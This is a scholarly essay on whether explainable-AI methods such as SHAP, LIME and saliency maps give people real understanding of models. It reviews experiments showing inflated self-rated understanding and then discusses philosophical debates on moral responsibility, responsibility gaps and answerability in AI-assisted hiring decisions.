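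## The feeling of understanding compared with the ability to predict

Asking people whether they understand a model is much quicker than testing whether they can predict what it will do, so researchers often judge explanations only by how well people say they understand the model. These ratings are a good substitute for testing only if people can tell how much they understand.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

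*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil showed that people overrate their understanding of everyday objects. After learning to use a seven-point scale, participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

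One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half saw a picture of each device in one piece, and the other half saw it with its parts exposed. The first group rated their understanding at 5.4 out of 7 on average and the second at 4.2, although the pictures of the parts contained more information about the mechanism.

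A chart of SHAP scores could mislead people in a similar way, though Zemla and Corral did not study AI. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, suggest that people who know which features a model uses, and how those features affected its output in a few cases, may feel they know how it reaches all its outputs. But the chart shows little about how the features interact.

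### Loan decisions explained with SHAP

To test this, Chromik and colleagues asked people to imagine lending money through an online platform. A model made of 100 decision trees used seven facts about each loan request to estimate the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Participants saw 16 requests at a time in a table, with each cell shaded red if that fact raised the estimated risk and blue if it lowered the risk. They could point at a cell to see its exact SHAP score, load new requests, and enter an imaginary borrower to see the model's estimate.

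A researcher guided 40 people through the study by video call. Another 107 paid online workers, all with degrees, did it unsupervised. The online workers first spent up to five minutes with the model's outputs and no explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model works, predicted its outputs for eight questions, and saw their results beside the correct answers and their SHAP scores. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

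| Stage just completed | Supervised participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring outputs without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring outputs with SHAP scores | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the crowd workers gave lower ratings than they had after exploring the explanations. The average rating fell by 0.9 points among supervised participants and 1.1 points among crowd workers. The crowd workers' final ratings were lower than the ones they gave before seeing any explanations.

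Only the supervised group closely followed the pattern that Rozenblit and Keil found, with ratings dropping significantly after people tried to explain the model. They spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with about seven for the crowd workers, whose ratings hardly changed at that stage. Crowd workers lowered their ratings significantly only after they learned their scores. That is less surprising, since anyone might feel less sure after a poor result, but it suggests that they had expected to do better. Making the predictions did not significantly lower ratings in either group, so people apparently couldn't tell from the attempt alone how badly they were doing.

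The predictions were better than random guesses. Six of the questions asked people to place the model's estimate in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. Supervised participants got an average of 2.85 questions right and crowd workers 2.66, while random guessing would average 1.86. On average, their answers were also closer to the correct range than random guesses.

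It isn't clear how much of this people learned from the SHAP scores, because everyone who took the prediction test had seen them and could also learn by entering imaginary borrowers. Similarly, the crowd workers' ratings may have risen from 4.33 to 4.75 because of the explanations, the extra time with the model, or both.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the false confidence arose. All six noticed that features interacted but often misjudged how much. Some remembered a striking combination, such as high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, and overlooked another feature that mattered, such as gender.

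### Higher ratings without better predictions

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) included the comparison group missing from the SHAP table study. A panel of 400 people in France imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group of 100 got no explanation. Another saw Shapley values for a neural network's decision, and a third saw counterfactuals, which stated how far the amount or duration would have to change for the same network to approve the loan. The last group saw the complete formula of a simpler model, written as a points system.

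Participants first rated how well they understood the algorithm, whether they could change their request to get the loan, and whether they could predict the result of another request. They then answered two test questions on each of these abilities. The table gives the average ratings out of 7 and the share of test questions answered correctly.

| | No explanation | Shapley values | Counterfactuals | Points system |
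|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: rating | 4.06 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.90 |
| Said whether a feature had helped or hurt | 53% | 76% | 58% | 68% |
| Changing the request: rating | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| Chose the change that would help | 25% | 28% | 53% | 68% |
| Predicting another request: rating | 3.93 | 4.31 | 4.36 | 5.02 |
| Predicted the effect of a different feature value | 39% | 40% | 28% | 61% |

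People shown Shapley values did best at saying whether a feature had counted for or against them. They also felt more able than people without an explanation to predict another request and to change their own, but they did no better on tests of those two abilities. One would expect this from how Shapley values work.

Some of the right answers went against common sense. Asking for €3,500 would have improved the chance of approval, and owning life insurance would have reduced it. This probably explains why so few people did well without the formula. With a less peculiar model, common sense would have given the right answers, which might have hidden the gap between ratings and ability.

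The evidence for overconfidence about prediction is modest, because the rating rose by only 0.38 points (p = 0.04) and a two-question test measures any ability crudely. The evidence is stronger for changing the request, where the rating rose by 0.49 points (p < 0.01) and test scores hardly improved.

Ratings of understanding can also favour the less useful kind of explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), another experiment with loans, people reported understanding feature-based explanations better than counterfactual ones. The French panel's ratings of understanding were also higher for feature-based explanations, yet people with counterfactuals were almost twice as good at finding a change that would get them the loan. But the counterfactuals made people worse at predicting the effect of features other than the loan's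 amount and duration, perhaps because they drew attention to those two alone.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation might raise people's confidence, or even their scores, simply by being there. To test for this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some people a placebo in the form of bar charts with bars of random length.

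In the study, 796 online workers compared pairs of models that estimated Airbnb prices, and judged which model would be more accurate on new listings. One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The new listings were all in New York, so the New York model was always the right answer. For each pair, workers saw both models' estimates and errors for one listing, and a chart of the features that supposedly mattered most. Depending on the group, the charts showed SHAP scores, the weights of one of two kinds of linear model, or random numbers.

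With the larger of two sets of features, people who saw SHAP charts chose correctly 70% of the time, and people who saw random charts as a placebo chose correctly 60% of the time. SHAP's lead was about nine points over the placebo, compared with 20 points over a coin toss. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who saw the random charts picked whichever model had the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which would have been correct in six of the ten comparisons. With the smaller set of features, SHAP's lead over the placebo was only three points (53% against 50%). One of the linear models did worse than the placebo on the larger set, at 47%.

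Choosing between models is a different task from predicting their outputs, but a placebo control would be just as useful in studies of felt understanding. Neither of the two loan experiments from 2021 had one, so any official-looking chart could have produced some of the rise in ratings.

In a study by Baer and colleagues, people who saw the least correct heatmaps predicted what the AI would do barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how it works. Among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed.

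### Whether people who feel they understand predict better

Hase and Bansal found no link between how confident people felt and how well they predicted the system's behavior. If there were such a link, people's ratings could be informative even if they were too high on average.

In the heatmap experiment, participants rated five statements, such as whether they understood the AI and whether the explanation seemed complete. The ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83), but their average correlations with accuracy were at most 0.24. The correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 for fully correct heatmaps, and most were close to zero for less correct ones.

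Part of this contrast is unavoidable. If people guessed 20 answers by tossing a coin, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For people with 70% and 55% correct heatmaps, the standard deviation was about 13 points. Almost everyone in those groups seems to have been guessing, so there was little real difference in ability for the ratings to reflect. The group with 85% correct heatmaps is more informative because its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Some members predicted very well, yet most of the group's ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. But with only about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.2, so the contrast between the 85% and 100% groups is uncertain.

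Baer and colleagues also split the people with fully correct heatmaps by how well they predicted. Higher ratings went with somewhat higher accuracy among those who got at least 80% right, but there was no clear relationship among the rest. If this holds up, a feeling of understanding is informative mainly for people who already predict well and have a correct explanation. Users of a real system rarely know whether they meet either condition.

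Ratings can also change with how an explanation is presented. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations raised people's ratings of both their understanding and their trust. In the paper's statistical analysis, the rise in felt understanding accounted for some of the rise in trust. Both ratings could be mistaken even though they rose together, so the result needs to be checked against a test of whether people can predict what the system will do.

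*Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that people rated a local feature-importance explanation as less detailed when a notice stated what it does and does not cover, even though the notice removed nothing from the explanation. The ratings rose again when a conversational assistant also supplied related information. A company that chose explanations by these ratings would therefore have a reason to omit the notice.

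### Whether a simplified account can give real understanding

*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) used the experiments by Keil and others to argue that people's sense of understanding often doesn't match their actual understanding, and that this may be true of scientists too. Philosophers who write about AI explanations disagree about what else understanding requires, particularly about whether people can get it from a partly false account. The question clearly applies to LIME, which describes a neural network with a linear formula that the network does not use.

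In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh arrange the positions from optimistic to pessimistic. At the pessimistic end, Babic and colleagues argue that such explanations are rationalisations. The reasons an explanation gives may not be the ones that produced the output, so it gives people "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the network better. Durán, another critic, compares these explanations to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which accounts for their apparent backward motion but is wrong about the cause.

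Fleisher, who is optimistic about these explanations, replies that scientists often use false models. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other, yet learning it helps students understand something about gases. On Fleisher's account, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and can use that information. LIME can provide such information because it simplifies. It gives unimportant features a weight of zero, so people know they can ignore those features, and it leaves out large changes to the input so that people can concentrate on small ones.

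Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that a useful account need not be wholly true. A subway map distorts distances, but passengers can rely on it because it has the right lines and stations. Similarly, a simpler model that approximates a network can help people understand how the parts of the system depend on each other, provided they know where the approximation fails. Páez argues that LIME scores and saliency maps on their own give people only a functional understanding, which is knowledge of which inputs go with which outputs. People can try out changes and generalise from the results, but in Páez's view, properly answering a "what if" question requires knowing how the model works. The distinction between approximate models and these methods is not sharp, since LIME itself fits an approximate model.

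Knoks and Raleigh agree with the optimists in principle but point out a weakness in the comparison with science. Physicists know what the gas law leaves out, so they can judge when the omission will matter. Nobody knows how a large neural network turns its input into an output, so it is hard to say what a simplified account of it leaves out.

Prediction tests are directly relevant to Fleisher's view, which treats the ability to use an explanation as part of understanding. The tests support the claim that attributions can provide understanding, since Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the wolf classifier and LIME helped with income records. But Grad-CAM maps did not help with foxes, and LIME did not help with hotel reviews, so each use needs its own test. The comparison with scientific models fits LIME better than SHAP. The gas law gives the pressure for a new volume, and LIME's formula gives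 an estimate for a slightly different input, while SHAP scores only divide up a single output.

The French panel's results fit Páez's doubts about attributions. People with Shapley values knew which way each feature had counted, but could not say what would happen if one changed. There is less evidence for the alternative Páez prefers, a simpler model that approximates the complex one. The points system helped people predict, but it was the model itself, not an approximation. The linear model that imitated BERT was an approximation, but it helped people edit hotel reviews and did not help them guess BERT's labels.

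The rating studies are good evidence of the false impression that Babic and colleagues describe, but weaker evidence that it arises because explanations are rationalisations that misrepresent the model. Even among people who saw fully correct heatmaps, more felt that they understood the AI than could predict it well or name the pattern it used, so people can evidently get a false sense of understanding from accurate information too.

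Durán's objection is harder to test this way, because Ptolemy's model predicted the positions of the planets quite well. Similarly, some of the people with fully correct heatmaps predicted well but named the wrong pattern. On Fleisher's account they may have understood something, since they could use what they had learned. Durán could reply that they had only found a rule that happened to work, and a higher score on the same test would not settle the disagreement.

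## Whether attributions give a decision-maker what moral responsibility requires

People who act on a model's output can harm others, and whether they deserve blame depends partly on what they knew. If a hiring manager rejects an applicant because a system ranked her low, he might learn from attribution scores that the ranking was unfair. Philosophers disagree about how much he must know to be morally responsible, and about whether the scores can give him that knowledge.

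### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing an answer

A person is causally responsible for a harm if it would not have happened had they acted differently. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe someone who switches on a light and, through a combination of circumstances nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She caused the harm, but it would be wrong to blame her.

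Someone is blameworthy when it is fitting for others to resent what they did, and perhaps to demand an apology or a penalty. Baum and colleagues call this accountability and focus mainly on it. Someone is answerable when others can reasonably ask for the reasons behind their decision. A manager might have to explain a poor decision, and regret it, without deserving anyone's anger.

### The responsibility gap

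Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 to describe machines that learn and act on their own, so that people may have too little control over them to be responsible for what they do. Baum and colleagues give the example of April, a job applicant whom a fully automated system ranks last because she is a Black woman. The company drops her without anyone looking at her application. No person decided to exclude her, so there may be nobody to blame.

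Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. The first is that people who can be blamed for a bad decision have an incentive to decide carefully. The second is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, who has been harmed by a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to be angry with, but many people helped build and run the system that harmed April, and it seems that April should be able to hold one of them to account.

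Baum and colleagues doubt that blaming the obvious candidates, the developers and the managers who bought the system, will work in many cases. So many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to say whose fault an output is, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen it. For instance, developers often cannot test for bias against gay applicants because the data don't record sexual orientation. Even the least biased system anyone could build might treat a few applicants unfairly without its developers having done anything wrong.

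They conclude that a person should usually make the final decision, with the system only giving recommendations. They allow exceptions for cases such as self-driving cars, which may have no time to hand over to a driver, and film recommendations, which matter too little to justify the effort. Their argument covers only moral responsibility, so the law could still make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

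### What Herbert cannot know

In the next version of the example, a human resources manager named Herbert makes the final decision. The system recommends rejecting April because of her race and gender, but doesn't reveal the reason. A trustworthy organisation has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably believes it is unbiased and follows the recommendation.

Whether the decision-maker is to blame depends on the epistemic condition. As Baum and colleagues state it, people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the descriptions that matter. Suppose a woman switches on a light and, with no way of knowing it, electrocutes someone. She is responsible for the action only under the description she knew, which is that she was flicking a switch.

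Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her, because nothing available to him shows why the system ranked her low. He also isn't at fault for not knowing, since he had good grounds to trust the accreditation. So he is not responsible for discriminating against her, and adding a human decision-maker has not closed the responsibility gap.

If an explanation shows Herbert that April's race and gender lowered her rank, he is in a position to know that following the recommendation would be discrimination. If it shows instead that the system relied on proxies, such as her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is a historically Black one, become suspicious, and check how the system ranks people with similar records. Baum and colleagues say only that explanations make the epistemic condition easier to meet. A manager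 who knows nothing about proxies may not become suspicious.

Whether someone is "in a position to know" depends on whether the phrase means having a chart of SHAP scores on the screen or being able to work out what the scores imply. When Baer and colleagues gave people correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 could name the pattern the AI used. If a company gives Herbert explanations that most people in his job would misread, he may look responsible even though he could not reasonably have known what he was doing. Blaming him would then be unfair and would take attention away from whoever chose the explanations.

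However, Herbert can't escape blame by refusing to look at an explanation. Baum and colleagues accept that people can be indirectly responsible for harm if their ignorance is their own fault. A manager who ignores a clear explanation is at fault for his ignorance.

### When Herbert and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues think Herbert is in an even worse position when he disagrees with the system. Suppose he has read the ten best applications and placed April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language, and has worked abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he should take the system's ranking seriously.

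The system may be biased or have a bug, or it may have found a pattern that Herbert missed, for instance that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, he can't tell which is true. Keeping April on the list may harm the company, and dropping her may wrong her. Either choice would be arbitrary, and he would make it without knowing whether he was harming the company or wronging her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for his decision.

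Even if Herbert and the system rarely disagree, the company gains from combining them only when the system's advice might change his mind and so improve his decision. Those are also the cases in which the missing explanation undermines his responsibility.

Herbert could also side with whichever of them has been right more often. Baum and colleagues grant that this sometimes helps, but a track record in hiring is hard to establish. As Robbins (2025) explains in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, no test can show that someone was the best candidate in the way a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous. Even if the person Herbert hires does well, somebody he rejected might have done better.

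The argument that Herbert needs an explanation is convincing, but having one wouldn't necessarily help him settle the disagreement correctly. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartment prices, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large errors. Baum and colleagues could rightly reply that responsibility requires an informed choice, not a correct one, but April would still lose the job if Herbert considered the explanation carefully and it misled him.

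### Whether a list of scores is a reason explanation

Baum and colleagues argue that a reason explanation, which states the considerations the recommendation was based on, serves Herbert best. People exchange such considerations when they disagree, and each can then check whether the other has missed something.

Philosophers separate normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acted on. A person who eats spinach for its iron has a motivating reason even if spinach is a poor source of iron. Herbert needs the system's equivalent of motivating reasons, because he wants to find its mistakes. Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as one of the system's reasons if it played the right role in producing the output, without supposing that the system is aware of anything.

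Such an explanation lets Herbert find out what kind of disagreement he has with the system. They may be working from different facts, such as how much experience April has, or they may agree on the facts but disagree about how they bear on hiring her. In one version of the case, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the system gives April no credit for the degree, and it also treats the bribe as evidence of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he sees a rich and well-connected family as an advantage. To compare his view with the system's, he needs to know that the system treated the bribe both as cancelling a reason to hire April and as a reason against hiring her.

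A reason explanation therefore has to state which information mattered, how strongly, in which direction, and whether it worked by strengthening, weakening or cancelling something else. Attribution scores supply the first three, at least when they are correct and have signs, but they don't supply the last. For example, suppose two systems score applicants, and April is compared with someone who has neither the degree nor the bribe.

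| | System A: the bribe cancels the degree | System B: the two simply add up |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, no bribe | +10 | +5 |
| Bribe, no degree | −5 | −10 |
| Both, as for April | −5 | −5 |
| Shapley value of the degree | +5 | +5 |
| Shapley value of the bribe | −10 | −10 |

The two systems have the same Shapley values, as the AND model and the average did. In system A, April scores −5 with or without her degree, but Herbert would read the +5 as credit for it. He would also be wrong about other applicants if he took the attribution scores at face value, because an honest Yale graduate gets 10 points from system A and only 5 from system B.

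Baum and colleagues make the same complaint about counterfactual explanations. If Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he still can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or cancelled something in her favour. They don't extend the complaint to attributions, but it also applies to Shapley values.

They say in a note that LIME's explanations are not themselves reason explanations but are a good starting point for one. If LIME highlights a giraffe's long neck, a person can extract the reason that the picture shows an animal with a long neck. If it highlights snow in a picture that the model labelled "wolf", the person can extract a bad reason and conclude that the model is faulty. But the person has to extract the reason, and the experiments with images suggest that this works only for some pictures. Snow is easy to name, whereas a highlight on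 a fox's ears gives people no clear reason to extract.

Baum and colleagues also propose building reason explanations the way LIME builds its scores. Software would fit a simpler system to the complex one's outputs for similar inputs, but the simpler system would use explicit reasons instead of a weighted sum. They leave open how to choose which reasons to show and how to show them without overwhelming people.

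Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects treating explanations of AI models as reason explanations. On one view, an agent's reasons are states that cause or dispose the agent to act and that involve seeing something as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how anything inside a black-box model could be such a state. On another view, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, so the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that models have neither, and that calling their explanations reasons may lead people to expect too much and rely on them too heavily. Graff suggests treating the explanations as causal instead.

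Herbert may not need to take a side in this dispute. To know that he is discriminating, he needs to know that April's race lowered her rank, and he can learn that from a causal explanation. Graff's objection matters more in the disagreement case, where Baum and colleagues want Herbert to weigh the system's considerations against his own as he would a colleague's. If a colleague says that April's degree counts in her favour, Herbert can ask why and expect the answer to fit the colleague's other decisions, but a score of +5 gives him no basis for that expectation.

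### Explanations that let people track the system

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, requires less of an explanation than Baum and colleagues do. People routinely judge each other's decisions from short statements of belief and purpose, without examining anyone's brain. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human decision, the same sort of explanation will often be enough to judge whether the decision was justified. The explanation should have roughly the form of a reason, which keeps it brief and meaningful, and it should let people predict the system's outputs "significantly better than chance", including for inputs that are new to the system.

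The second requirement is a check on the first. If a parole board says it refused release because of a prisoner's past offences, an observer who accepts this reason should be able to predict what the board will do with similar prisoners. If those predictions keep failing, the stated reason was probably not the real one. But prediction alone isn't enough. Zerilli points out that someone could simulate an agent accurately without knowing why it acts as it does.

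The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks it is worthwhile to talk as if models have beliefs as long as this helps people predict them, but does not claim that models literally have beliefs.

This is the easiest of the philosophical positions to test, and the results are mixed. Zerilli's main example is a network that labelled animals as wolves when there was snow in the picture, and saliency maps helped people predict what a similar network would do. In several other experiments, attributions did not clearly improve people's predictions, which suggests that those explanations were not good enough to judge a decision by.

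Beating chance is also too low a standard, because people can learn to predict a model from its outputs without any explanation. Zerilli suggests also requiring that people predict a model from its explanations at least as well as they predict human officials from theirs. Zerilli concedes that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives, and none of the prediction experiments compared how well people predict models with how well they predict officials.

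Attributions also provide less than Zerilli's account of what a model has learned. In one illustration, a parole system rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence scores above 8 for seriousness and they are over 21. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence of seriousness 7 will get a low rating. An attribution would show how much seriousness and age each lowered this prisoner's rating, but not the thresholds or the fact that both conditions have to hold. Zerilli accepts that local methods will probably fall short when many features contribute about equally, because a list short enough to read would leave out too much to support good predictions.

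Some decisions remain hard to judge even with an accurate explanation. A medical model might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A person has to know this to see that the model's advice could be dangerous. Herbert would face the same difficulty if the system marked April down for a combination of strengths and nobody knew why people with that combination leave their jobs.

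### Whether scores can justify a conclusion

A similar question arises in a dispute about AI in science. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the view that scientists have to trust one another because no member of a large team can check everyone's work. On this view, such trust is possible only between people who can take responsibility for what they do. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if somebody trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it, but nobody does both for an opaque AI system.

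In a later exchange, Koskinen argued that explanation methods don't repair this, because they don't provide justificatory reasons, which let other researchers judge whether a result is valid. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease might cite plaques on a brain scan, thorough training and a good record of past diagnoses. That would normally satisfy colleagues, although neither they nor the radiologist can observe everything that went on in the radiologist's mind. Peters argues that an AI system with a good explanation method can offer similar grounds for accepting its output. LIME and SHAP can indicate how much a feature such as race or gender contributed to an output, so developers can check whether that feature had an improper influence.

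The comparison works best where people already know what a highlighted feature means. Plaques support the diagnosis because doctors know they are a sign of Alzheimer's disease. A heatmap over a region with no known connection to the disease would show doctors where the evidence was but give them no reason to accept the diagnosis. The radiologist's training and past accuracy are also much of the reason to accept the diagnosis, and a developer can report a model's accuracy without any attribution.

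Peters recommends combining several methods because none is foolproof. Developers could compare LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, for example, or hide the features a method highlights and see whether the model gets worse. These checks are sensible but weaker than they sound. Krishna and colleagues found that methods often disagree because they measure different things. The results of tests that hide features also depend heavily on what replaces the hidden features.

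Robbins is more sceptical and doubts that anyone can check such explanations at all. People use machine learning to find patterns they can't put into words, so any explanation in words or simple scores is a translation from a language nobody can read. Robbins compares this to being told that a German phrase means "have a nice day" when one knows no German. This goes too far, because people can test what an explanation predicts. If it implies that the system would rank April higher with a different postcode, someone can change the postcode and run the system. A wrong prediction shows that part of the explanation is wrong, though passing the test doesn't prove that all of it is right.

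Robbins also argues that explanations have no ethical value where outputs such as "good candidate" can't be verified, because people should be debating the considerations themselves and an explanation only puts one opaque process on top of another. Hiring committees should debate what makes a good candidate, but Herbert might still learn from an explanation that the system relies on a consideration his committee had already ruled out, which would be valuable to him and to April.

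Koskinen and Peters argue about epistemic responsibility, which means being able to vouch for how a result came about. According to Peters's quotations, Koskinen thinks developers may well be morally responsible for building tools they can't vouch for in this way. Even if Koskinen is right about science, someone may still be to blame when an opaque system does harm.

Peters and Zerilli both rely on the fact that human minds are opaque too. But Peters had argued earlier, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque. When people give a reason for a decision, they often feel bound to act on it afterwards, so the reason helps others to predict them. A SHAP score does not constrain what the model does next in this way.

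### Prediction without explanation

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that people who deploy a system mainly need to predict what it will do. Soldiers have used autonomous weapons such as missile-defence guns for decades. They need to know when such a weapon will work and when it won't, but Wood sees no clear reason why they should also be able to explain each of its actions. Explanations are mostly useful to the engineers who design systems and investigate their faults.

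Wood compares an advanced AI system to a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind but learns from long experience when it will obey and when it may not, and Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible if something goes wrong. An animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs behave as they do and still be worse than the handler at predicting this dog. Wood can tell apart six ways his own dog sniffs, including a faster sniff that means food is nearby. Describing them to a stranger would not help much, because the stranger doesn't know how fast the dog usually sniffs.

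Explanations could even do harm in combat, where nobody has time to read a long one and a short one may omit whatever caused a mistake. Wood repeats an example in which nearly identical heatmaps explained why the same photograph of a dog might be labeled "Siberian husky" or "flute". He also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and give systems to people who haven't trained with them.

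Some of the prediction evidence supports Wood. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people learned much more about a model from seeing its answers than from heatmaps, and several experiments found that explanations raised people's confidence without improving their predictions. But experience doesn't always make people good at predicting a model. Arora and colleagues' participants were still poor at guessing a model's labels after testing hundreds of texts. Handlers of military AI have years with a system rather than an hour, but nobody has tested how well they predict what it will do.

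Wood's argument is harder to apply to hiring. After a year with the system, Herbert might predict its rankings very well. He could foresee that it will put April near the bottom and still not know that her race is the cause, because applicants differ in many ways at once. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants similarly predicted well but named the wrong pattern. To know that he is discriminating, Herbert would have to predict how the system would rank the same application from a white man. This is counterfactual simulation, and everyday experience rarely includes such pairs of applications.

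The difference lies partly in what can go wrong. When a weapon hits the wrong target, the mistake is usually obvious afterwards, and the operator's task was to foresee it. But a discriminatory ranking may look like any other, and Herbert can wrong April even if the system does exactly what he expected.

### Answers owed to the people affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, shifts attention to the person affected by a decision. He begins with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for an action only if it originates in them and they know what they are doing. Aristotle says people can be ignorant of, among other things, the instrument they are using. A judge who lengthens a sentence on the advice of a system she doesn't understand is ignorant in this way.

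Coeckelbergh argues that such a judge also fails the defendant, because someone who faces a longer sentence has a right to ask why, and a human being has to answer. Technical explanations matter because they help the judge answer. The system therefore needs to be only as transparent as that answer requires, and developers should find out what explanations the people affected want.

Judging by the French loan study, Shapley values could help Herbert answer correctly if April asks whether something in her application counted against her, as they helped the French panel. They would probably help very little if she asks what she could change before applying again.

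Herbert might also give April a confident but wrong answer, because people often draw conclusions that a chart doesn't support. An explanation that makes him sound well informed could then leave her worse off than an admission that he doesn't know. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor raises the more general problem that the moral arguments for giving people explanations often seem to call for ones that are difficult or impossible to get from automated systems.

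Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an answer even when they are not at fault. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part in it, explain what happened and assure them that he took care.

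On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. Most philosophers would add that the harm must reflect the person's judgement, and so would say the driver is not answerable. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument against them, and defends his view as the best explanation of what the driver ought to do after the accident.

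Herbert seems to meet both of Kiener's conditions, because he rejected April and hiring managers have an obligation to guard against discrimination. He would owe her an answer even if he had no way of knowing about the bias. Kiener thinks many of the people who build, test and use an AI system will be answerable in this way, so the difficulty is too much responsibility rather than too little.

On this view, attributions matter less to whether anyone is responsible. Kiener stresses that answerability differs from explainability, and that a short answer can be enough. Herbert could tell April that he relied on an accredited system, that he did not know it was biased, and that he is sorry. Attribution scores might help him say more. But April may want someone to blame, and Herbert did nothing wrong, so his answer won't give her that. Kiener's account fills a gap in answerability but not the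 gap in blameworthiness that concerns Baum and colleagues.

### Finding a forbidden feature and foreseeing other decisions

These positions require different kinds of knowledge. To know that he is wronging April, Herbert needs to find out whether her race or gender lowered her rank. To use the system responsibly for the next few hundred applicants, he needs to predict how it will rank them. Attributions are better suited to the first task.

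Suppose one system takes 20 points off the score of Black women and nobody else. Another takes 10 points off for being Black and 10 for being a woman. The table shows how each would change the scores of four applicants with April's qualifications.

| Applicant | Penalty for Black women only | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 0 | 0 |
| Black man | 0 | −10 |
| White woman | 0 | −10 |
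| Black woman (April) | −20 | −20 |

With the white man as the baseline, April's Shapley values are −10 for race and −10 for gender under both systems. Herbert can see that her race and gender both counted against her, so he knows he would be discriminating if he followed the recommendation. He can't tell from these values whether the system would also penalise a Black man, but he could find out by running it on the other three applications.

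The experiments fit this division fairly well, since saliency maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bug or a bias.

Finding a forbidden feature is still harder than the example suggests. A large negative score for race is good evidence that the system used it, unless the software computes the version of SHAP that can credit an unused feature for its correlation with a used one. A score of zero is much weaker evidence that the system didn't use race, because positive and negative effects can cancel out in a Shapley value. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of check on whether a model relies on a particular feature.

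Many hiring systems also don't take race as an input. Its influence may be spread over a postcode, a university and several hobbies, each with a small attribution score, and a method that lists only the top few features could leave them all out. Zerilli considers the reverse case, in which an explanation cites race although the model used only age and criminal history. That explanation would be partly misleading about how the model works, but it would be valuable if it accurately predicted the model's scores, because it would reflect a real pattern in who gets a high score.

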